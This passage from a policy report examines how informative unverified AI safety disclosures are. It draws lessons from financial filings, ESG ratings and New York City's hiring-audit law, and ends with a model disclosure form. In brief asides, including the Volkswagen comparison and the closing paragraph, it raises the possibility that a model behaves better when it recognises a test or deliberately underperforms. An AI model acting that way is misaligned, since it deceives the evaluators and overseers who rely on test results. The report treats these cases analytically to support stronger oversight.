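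These two teams disagree more about whether better design can improve disclosure than about how well it has worked so far. But in some of the success stories, unlike with AI disclosures, someone independent has already checked the facts, so readers can rely on a few stars or a single letter. The US road-safety agency works out rollover ratings itself, and inspectors grade restaurants' hygiene. If a regulator turned unverified system cards into star ratings, people might well use them, but they would be trusting the developer without knowing it.

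The length of disclosures is becoming less of an obstacle for readers. Mamirov and colleagues showed that language models can grade documentation cheaply, and anyone can ask a chatbot to find the passage on child safety, though the chatbot doesn't have access to the developer's test logs.

### How many investors open an annual report?

Companies' annual reports to the SEC should attract more careful readers than most documents, because they contain audited figures and their readers have money at stake. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests for these reports in the SEC's server logs from 2003 to 2012. The average listed company's report received a total of 28.4 requests on the day of filing and the day after. The median company's report received only nine on the first day, according to the passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads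 Financial Reports?* (2018).

The logs miss some readers because investors also get company information from Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance and companies' own websites, as Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*. Researchers must also separate people from automated downloads, and *Using the EDGAR Log File Data Set* found that different methods can give results that differ by up to 27% for annual reports. An error of that size would put the average between about 21 and 36, which is still tiny.

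Nobody appears to have published similar counts for AI system cards. A card for a famous new model probably gets far more than 28 readers in its first two days, because journalists and bloggers look for news in it. Cards for lesser-known models may get very few readers, although the experiment on Hugging Face suggests that some users notice when a card improves.

A few investors who read disclosures can protect the rest if they trade on what they find and the share price moves. This doesn't always happen. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018) notes that annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, and that prices seem not to respond to some potentially significant disclosures. Safety documents have an extra problem, because an investor who finds a weak safeguard can profit from it only if it is likely to affect the company's earnings,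 which it won't if the harm falls entirely on outsiders.

### Professionals who distrust the reports and use them anyway

Responsible investors choose companies partly for their social and environmental conduct, so they have to read sustainability reports or something based on them. For *The quality of sustainability reports and impression management*, Diouf and Boiral (2017) interviewed 33 analysts, fund managers, consultants and other responsible investment specialists in Canada about reports that follow GRI's guidelines.

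Almost 90% of respondents believed that most companies leave out information that could damage their reputation. About 70% said they compared companies' data with other sources. One specialist's research group generally looked for bad news in press reviews and on the websites of organisations such as Greenpeace, rather than in companies' own documents. About 70% also found GRI's indicators too general and vague to compare companies, or one company's performance over time.

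Yet about 90% of the interviewees thought GRI had substantially improved the reports, and practitioners used them regularly. They valued the common format and looked for bad news in other sources. This suggests that an unverified document can be useful to professionals who know what it is likely to omit and have other evidence to consult. The interviewees were describing their own habits, though, and may check other sources less often than they say. Diouf and Boiral also recruited many of them through earlier interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar views.

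Two remarks in the interviews are more worrying. The head of a research firm said that companies that publish a lot do better in the evaluations because they can fill in more of the indicators. A specialist who assessed companies' environmental records thought an audit by GRI would be more reliable than one by a third party. GRI checks only the form of reports, so unless the specialist was speaking hypothetically, they had mistaken that check for verification.

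### Are a few experts enough?

People usually defend documents that hardly anyone reads by saying that a few experts can read them and tell everyone else what matters. ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings are a good test of this. Rating agencies read companies' reports, add other information and sell the resulting scores to investors. If the reports let experts work out how a company behaves, different agencies should give it similar scores.

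Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG rating agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that one ESG rating explains only 13% of the variation in another, compared with nearly 82% for credit ratings. Squaring 0.54 gives 29%, which is higher than the *Journal*'s estimate but still far below the figure for credit ratings. Credit raters have an easier task because they are all trying to predict whether a borrower will repay, and they start from audited accounts.

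Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that more disclosure led ESG raters to disagree more, not less. Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in the summary of an earlier draft, report that the result held when they compared companies with themselves over time, and when they studied companies that new laws had forced to disclose. These tests address the objection that large or controversial companies both disclose more and divide opinion.

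Disclosure could make graders disagree more, as in this invented example. Two graders score AI developers' safeguards from 0 to 100. One gives credit for every procedure the developer describes, and the other only for test results. A developer that publishes nothing gets 0 from both. It then publishes 40 pages describing its procedures, with no test results. The first grader now gives it 80 and the second still gives it 0, though neither has made a mistake.

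Adding a number to a disclosure might not settle a disagreement between graders. If the developer reports that its model refused 97% of 400 requests, one grader may accept this as a good result while another wants to know who wrote the requests. If the developer doesn't say and nobody can inspect the logs, neither grader can prove the other wrong. If the developer had used a standard test that outsiders had checked, the graders could agree on what happened, even if they still disagreed about how much it mattered.

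A discussant's slides on *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* suggest that raters might instead disagree because they use different templates. They might read every sentence the same way and still disagree because they are trying to measure different things. In that case, verifying the reports would help little. The slides also quote the paper's acknowledgment that its data could not separate the two mechanisms it proposed.

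Berg and colleagues' results suggest both explanations are partly right. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from covering different topics and 6% from weighting them differently. Standard, verified figures might reduce the disagreement over measurement but would do little about the other two sources. The same was true of the two checklists that scored xAI so differently.

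More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean readers have learned less. When a company publishes nothing, the agencies may agree only because they all make the same guess. Readers can also average the scores. If 54% of the variation in each agency's scores reflected something that all six detect, and the rest were independent errors, the shared part would make up about 88% of the variation in the average. But all six could be detecting how well a company writes about itself, and averaging doesn't reduce errors that they all pick up from the same report.

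A few experts can be enough to assess a disclosure if they have other evidence to check it against. The Midas Project had a second OpenAI document to compare with the framework, and METR had Anthropic's internal data. An expert with only one unverified document can explain it to others, but can't tell them whether it is true.

### Who uses documents about AI?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether a leading AI developer's system card changed a purchase, an insurance premium or an official's decision. The clearest sign of official use is a report that the EU's AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary material insufficient before sending formal questions. Research on smaller developers and their customers shows more about everyday use.

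*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 developers who build software with models from Hugging Face. Of those who rated documentation, 37.5% called it critical to their choice of model, and only model size was rated critical more often. When asked for their three main worries, 42.1% named performance that falls short of the published claims, and 31.6% named incomplete or unclear documentation. When information is missing, these developers look for it elsewhere, test the model themselves or choose another one.

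So an omission can drive away some of a model's users, as Grossman's argument about unlabelled boxes would predict, though many stay and run their own tests. These developers can find out in an afternoon whether a model is too slow or inaccurate for their purpose, but they can't easily find out whether it would help a terrorist, and the survey didn't focus on that kind of safety. Only about 5% of the people invited replied, and they probably care more about documentation than those who didn't.

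The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments in the US, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions and reviews the answers mainly for completeness. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, the most relevant study of government buyers, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

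Most FactSheets explained fairly well what the product was for. But 21 of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. Many vendors build on other companies' models, so they couldn't answer questions about training data.

Vendors often treated the FactSheet as advertising. Some officials wanted to use it to assess quality, while one cared only about whether the product solved the problem. The FactSheet was most useful for starting a conversation. For instance, if a vendor writes that it deals with bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask what the reviewers do. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to rely on it for technical evaluation. They didn't measure whether any FactSheet changed a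 purchasing decision.

Disclosure was compulsory for some hospital software. From January 2025, certified health-record software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included its intended use, training data, performance and known risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. The design was promising by Fung and colleagues' account, because clinicians could get the information from software they already used.

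In October 2026, the US health department issued a final rule eliminating the requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the department's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. This is weak evidence that clinicians ignored the cards. The requirement was only about a year old when the department proposed eliminating it, and perhaps nobody had measured whether the cards were useful.

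No study seems to have examined whether insurers use model cards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists what insurers should ask a company that uses AI agents, including how much the agents do without supervision, who manages the risks, and what the test and incident logs contain. Model cards aren't on the list. Trout and colleagues prefer audits and repeated testing to questionnaires, which customers often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Several of them work for insurers or organisations that audit AI, so they may have an interest in recommending more tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues that insurers need verified, standardised data.

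Insurers may currently have little use for any document about AI risk. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. An insurer that doesn't yet price AI risk can't use a model card to adjust its premium for that risk.

Rival developers are the readers vendors fear most. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public-records requests to get anything it wrote for a government. Another would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". Only about 13% of the people who publish models on Hugging Face told Ajibode and colleagues that competition often or always kept them from documenting fully, while almost two-thirds blamed a lack of time. Neither study shows how often rivals read the documents, but rivals can probably understand them better than anyone else in the table,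 because they run similar tests. When a developer leaves out its methods to keep them from rivals, buyers and insurers can't see them either.

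## Which design features make an unverified disclosure informative?

Lawmakers have little control over who reads a safety document, but they can decide what a developer must include. Any developer can meet some requirements with a sentence of boilerplate. Other requirements are harder for careless developers to meet than for careful ones, and only these help readers tell the two apart. Most of the evidence on which requirements do this comes from company filings, pollution reports and hiring software.

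### Numbers, units and methods

Since 2005 the SEC has required listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and critics have long called these sections boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether more specific sections are more useful. Their software counted the names of people, places and organisations in each section, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. A company scores higher if it writes that its China business depends on Microsoft than if it writes that a geographic segment depends on a supplier. Accounting students scored a sample by hand, and their scores largely matched the software's.

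In the three days around the filing, share prices moved more, up or down, and more shares changed hands when the risk section was specific. To check whether specificity only reflected the type of company, Hope and colleagues compared companies' 2006 specificity scores with their price movements between 2001 and 2004, before the rule existed, and found no relationship.

They also looked at analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company as well as their main one. If the analysts judge risk well, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should mean that the share price later ends up further from the main one. This was true only for companies with more specific risk sections.

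These results show that readers use specific details, but not that the details are accurate, because a false detail can move a share price as much as a true one. Companies with more to lose from competitors also wrote vaguer sections, and the price and trading effects appeared only among companies with little to lose. The second finding is the bigger problem for AI because frontier developers have a great deal to lose. A rule that only encourages them to be specific will probably fail on the subjects that matter most, so an effective rule would have to prescribe each item.

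*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard with 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The criteria include the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the margin of error and a comparison with human experts. For most criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller one.

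The standard's designers tried to rule out superficial compliance by asking specific questions instead of open ones. A developer has to state what experience the question writers had and whether someone independent reviewed the answers, so a general account of how it built the test isn't enough. The standard also counts only what is in the report itself, which keeps developers from scattering the details across several documents. But it grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a terrible test.

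Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing fully how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-described test in Google's report met five of the 19 that applied to it, and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23.

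Reed and colleagues show what such gaps can hide. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. A reader would conclude that the new model was no better. OpenAI stated in the report that it had used a version of the test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

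OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation that didn't exist yet, so this was probably not a trick. But a developer that wanted to hide progress could do the same thing deliberately while publishing only true numbers. Specific disclosure items make it riskier to invent results, but do much less to stop a developer from choosing a flattering test.

The other two reports gave readers too little context. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest, though on one of them the experts had taken a harder version. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for facts or for planning. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% also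 has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

Prescribing a common measure doesn't solve the problem by itself, as New York City found with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are selected, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under an old rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

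Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Auditors did not all calculate the ratio in the same way. The law compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison. Some auditors also used test data in place of real applicants, and some generated the scores with a random-number function. The law also lets employers pool their data with that of other employers using the same tool, so a ratio on a company's website may be based on few or none of its own applicants.

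Missing data was the most common fault. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex had applied in the example above, and all were women. The women's success rate could then be anything from 20%, if none of the 100 got through, to 70%, if they all did, so their ratio to the men's 50% could be anything from 0.4 to 1.4. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share would be 28%.

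A refusal rate has the same weakness. Percentages are a standard unit, but a developer can reach 97% by excluding requests it considers ambiguous or by writing easy ones, and the form will look just as complete. A rule that requires developers to report the rate should also require them to report how many requests they left out and why.

### Old versions beside new ones

Companies tend to reuse last year's text in their reports, so a change usually means somebody had a reason to make it. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared the language and construction of American companies' quarterly and annual reports over time. They found that buying shares in companies whose reports stayed the same and betting against those whose reports changed would have beaten the return expected for that level of risk by up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year.

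Changes in annual reports also predicted companies' later earnings, profits, news and bankruptcies. Share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that investors missed this information because they weren't comparing the reports with earlier ones.

This works because leaving a false sentence in place is risky. A company whose biggest customer is about to leave can't safely repeat that its customers are loyal. The state bans on false statements put similar but weaker pressure on AI developers to keep their documents up to date.

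It is less clear how much a reader can conclude from a single change. The strategy bet on many companies at once, so it could make money even if most edits meant nothing. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and their oldest frameworks are only a few years old. But someone interested in a dozen companies can read every edit and ask for an explanation, which an investor in thousands of companies can't.

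Readers can make these comparisons only if the old version still exists. Under Local Law 144, some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, overwriting it. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies, but had to drop one report that disappeared before they had saved it. They found 25 reports for 2023, and a successor for only 13 of them. Even when they had both years' reports, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of the tool, the applicants or the method, since the audits didn't give the tool's version number.

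They recommend that employers keep every old audit online and that the city keep its own copies. The same rule would cost AI developers almost nothing. Under California's law, developers decide which changes to their frameworks are material enough to publish, and nobody keeps an official archive.

A developer could defeat the comparison by rewriting the whole document every year, which would hide one important edit among hundreds. It could rename a test or alter it slightly, so that readers have no earlier score to compare with the new one. It could also put the change in a different document, as OpenAI did when it published its narrower reading of its cybersecurity rule in a safety report and not in the framework. Requiring developers to mark their changes would help against the first tactic, and requiring them to report the previous model's score on the new test would help against the second.

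### Claims that other people's data can contradict

American factories estimate how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year and report the totals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency can't measure every chimney, but its monitors record the concentration of some chemicals in the air. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with the monitor readings. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

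A monitor also picks up traffic and other factories, so a mismatch in one place is weak evidence about any one plant. Marchi and Hamilton therefore used a test that needs no monitor next to the plant. In many real-world datasets, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Made-up numbers tend not to follow it. If the first digits of monitor readings for a chemical follow a similar declining pattern, the first digits in accurate factory reports should too.

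The digit test can't catch every kind of dishonesty. Multiplying every figure by the same number preserves the pattern, so a factory that measured its emissions carefully and then reported half of each figure would pass. Researchers who later ran the test on the register's figures found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation, which is stronger evidence against mass invention than against understatement.

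The accuracy of such figures can also change with the rules around them. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to study factories' reports on lead before and after a major change in the EPA's rules in 2001. They concluded that the reports had become more accurate, which they call a puzzle.

AI has a few equivalents of the EPA's monitors, including SecureBio's retest of o3 and o1 and publishers' server logs. A developer makes its claims easier to contradict by using a public test, naming the exact model version and describing the test conditions. It then has to consider that somebody may soon repeat the test.

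This deterrent works only where somebody collects the data. The EPA paid for its monitors, but no government runs a comparable network for AI models. Outsiders can measure little about how a company uses models internally or how staff respond to a failed test, so a developer could make its boldest claims about those subjects. It could also report results for a version without safeguards that outsiders can't access.

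A company can also cheat an outside test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected a test. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test could make the results misleading in the same way, without anyone at the company intending it.

### Making silence mean something

Of all the design features, requiring an answer in every box makes a completeness check most useful. If a document doesn't mention a test, a reader can't tell whether the developer hid a bad result or never ran the test, which is the problem in Dye's model of disclosure. A form can remove this doubt by requiring the developer to give the result, write "none", or give a reason for leaving the result out. An official who knows nothing about AI can spot an empty box, and a developer that writes "none" when it has a result has made a false statement.

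Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their hiring and promotion tools. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would have to publish an audit.

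For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for what 391 employers had published, as a job applicant would, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers, and 13 employers had notices telling applicants about the tools. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. They may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. They may also have been waiting for an auditor, posted the audit somewhere obscure, or decided not to publish the results after seeing them. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot count the employers that fail to comply.

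An applicant learns little from finding that an employer has posted no audit. Suppose that half of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers (nobody knows the real share). About 9% of those employers would then have posted an audit. An applicant who initially sees a 50% chance that an employer uses such a tool, and finds no audit, should lower that estimate only to 48%.

Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish. The largest possible fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published audit with a bad ratio could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. In the first small set of audits, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, as one would expect if employers with worse results were deciding that the law didn't apply to them. In the larger collection, just over half of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings may not conflict, because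 each audit contains many ratios.

The city also did a poor job of checking the audits that companies did post. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller on the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

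Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems the state identified concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in the subject because their firm, DCI, produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The state called the problems potential because it had not investigated each company, and the city declined to commit to investigating them all.

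The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could hardly have had any under a law like this. It accepted most of the state's recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding offenders without waiting for complaints. That may change, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, an interest in algorithmic decision-making, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement.

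California's computing threshold for frontier models is much more precise than "substantially assist". But outsiders can't see how much computing a developer used, so if a model comes out without a transparency report, they can't be sure whether the law required one. Developers also judge whether their own frameworks' triggers apply, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A law could partly solve these problems by requiring every sizeable developer to state, for each new model, whether the model is over the threshold and which dangers on a fixed list the developer tested for.

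McCaslin and colleagues include some of these features in their standard. A developer without a human comparison must explain why and offer a different comparison. It may withhold sensitive details only if it gives them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it received them.

The evidence for compulsory answers is indirect. The theory is strong, and Local Law 144 is a good example of what goes wrong without them, but no study seems to have compared the same rule with and without them. GRI's experience suggests that requiring answers can also encourage false ones. Companies that wanted an A had to explain every indicator they left out, and many avoided the embarrassment of doing so by claiming to have reported indicators that they hadn't.

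A developer that expects a bad result can decline to run the test and truthfully write "none", though readers can then see that the test is missing. Reasons for omitting a test can become boilerplate, so a regulator would do better to offer a short list of acceptable reasons than a blank space.

### Checks that come later

A company's audited accounts eventually show whether its profit forecast was right. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, argue that independent verification of the accounts therefore makes forecasts more credible, which they call the confirmation hypothesis. Using audit fees to measure how thoroughly auditors check the accounts, they found that companies that paid higher fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, and that investors learned more from those forecasts.

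Companies choose how much to spend on auditors, so a well-run company might simply buy better audits and also make better forecasts. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied a case where companies had less choice. When Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and they then issued forecasts more often. They may also have been trying to reassure investors after their old auditor's failure, but the two studies together make a fairly strong case that auditing affects companies' forecasts.

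A regulator can make one document more honest by verifying a different one later, and this idea is useful for AI. Safety claims have no equivalent of the annual accounts, but developers could make forecasts that readers can check against their next system card. One of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria is whether a report predicts how well models will perform in the near future. If a developer predicted that its next model would score below 50% and it scored 70%, readers would learn how far to trust the developer's judgement. Developers could game this by forecasting a range so wide that the result is almost certain to fall within it.

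An audit can have an effect without covering everything. Suppose a system card contains 100 figures, 10 of them false, and an auditor picks 20 at random and traces them to the logs. The auditor has about a 90% chance of catching at least one false figure. If only one figure is false, the chance is 20%. Random audits are therefore good at deterring a company from inventing many figures, but they would probably miss a single false one, even if it mattered most. An auditor should always check the few results on which the decision to release a model depends, and sample the rest.

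California's maximum penalty is trivial for a large developer, but larger penalties could make disclosures less informative if they apply only to false statements, because vague statements would then be the safest choice.

Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the list of risks American securities law requires from companies may count as "meaningful cautionary language", which protects them from some lawsuits over their forecasts. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to list every risk they can think of, in general terms. Liability for false specifics works best when the disclosure form requires AI developers to give specifics.

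Someone also has to discover the lie, and under laws like California's that will often be an employee. Local Law 144 likewise relies on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. According to Timko and Schmidt, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city received very few complaints, and it declined to research why. A state that relies on whistleblowers to expose false safety claims should make similar test calls, since a lack of complaints may only mean that they aren't getting through. A developer could also limit what its staff are able to report by letting only a few people see the full results.

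### How strong is the evidence?

No study appears to have tested whether any of these features makes AI safety documents more accurate, so the ratings for AI in the table are judgements.

| Feature | Why a false or empty entry costs more | Evidence elsewhere | Strength for AI | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific items with units and methods | A wrong figure can be exposed, and boilerplate doesn't fit the box | Investors and analysts use specifics (Hope and colleagues) | Moderate | Choose an easier test, or leave awkward cases out of the count |
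| Comparison over time | An outdated claim must be changed in public or left in place as a falsehood | Changes predict bad news (Cohen and colleagues) | Moderate, with few developers to compare | Rewrite everything, rename tests, or make the change in another document |
| Claims that outside data can contradict | Anyone with the data can show that the claim is wrong | Monitors didn't always match factories' reports (Marchi and Hamilton) | Strong for public tests, weak for internal practices | Make bold claims only where outsiders have no data |
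| Compulsory "none" answers and reasons | Hiding a result requires a lie instead of a gap | Silence meant little without them (*Null Compliance*) | Moderate, from theory and one bad example | Don't run the test, or give a stock reason |
| Later confirmation | A wrong forecast damages trust in the next one | Verified accounts go with better forecasts (Ball and colleagues) | Weak until developers make forecasts | Forecast a very wide range |
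| Occasional audits, liability and whistleblowers | A lie may bring a penalty | Mixed, since liability can reward vague warnings (Huang and colleagues) | Moderate if specifics are compulsory | Write generally, and tell few staff the full results |

The features support each other, and any one of them alone is fairly easy to get around. A duty to be specific produces claims that a developer can be held liable for, and requiring developers to report the previous score makes it harder for them to switch tests.

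### One entry, rewritten

A hypothetical model card might say, "We tested the model for biological risks with the help of outside experts. It improved on its predecessor but remained below our threshold for concern." This entry would pass a completeness check that requires only a mention of a test, an outside contribution and a conclusion. It would also be true of almost any model whose developer set the threshold high enough.

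The same developer could instead have to fill in the following boxes. All the details are invented too.

| Box | Answer |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Version 4.2, the version released, with refusals switched off |
| Danger | A person with a science degree but no laboratory training tries to make a known virus |
| Test | A public set of 150 questions about failed experiments, all used; one example attached |
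| Changes to the standard test | None |
| Method | Ten attempts per question, with web search; average score |
| Score, with margin of error | 41% (33% to 49%) |
| Previous model, same test | 33% |
| Human comparison | 20 virologists from outside the company, 30% |
| Threshold, and date set | 50%, set on 2 April; test run on 14 April |
| Previous threshold, and reason for change | 40%; the questions proved easier than laboratory work |
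| Consequence of reaching the threshold | Release waits for an outside test of the safeguards |
| Outside confirmation of the score | None; no time before release |
| Relevant tests not run or not reported | One not run, a laboratory trial with volunteers; cost |
| Forecast for the next model | 45% to 60% |

An official could check this form without knowing any biology. The score must be a percentage with a range, the threshold must have a date, and an answer of "none" must include a reason wherever the form requires one. "The model performed well" would fail, and software could do most of the checking.

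Everything in the vague entry is true, but the form would worry a reader much more than the entry would. The model beat the virologists by 11 points. It would have crossed the threshold that applied until 12 days before the test. The new threshold is only one point above the top of the margin of error, and the developer expects its next model to approach or pass it. The "outside experts" were people who took the same test for comparison, and nobody outside the company confirmed the model's score.

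The developer may have good answers, and perhaps the questions really are easier than laboratory work. But a journalist, a customer or the AI Office now knows what to ask. To hide any of this, the developer would have had to enter a number or date that some of its own staff knew was false, whereas the vague entry let it do so without lying.

The official still can't tell whether the score was 41% or 51%, whether staff ran the test 20 times and kept the ten worst attempts, whether somebody chose the new threshold after seeing the results and backdated it, or whether the developer ran other tests that it doesn't mention. An auditor with the logs and dated internal records could settle most of these points.

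Outsiders could run the public questions on the released model, but its refusals would be switched on, so a low score would prove little. Even an auditor with every log might not be able to tell whether the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or how much better it would have done if the testers had tried harder. Nor can an auditor tell from the records whether a model that answers questions about failed experiments would help an untrained person make a virus, because that would take the laboratory trial that the developer decided was too expensive.
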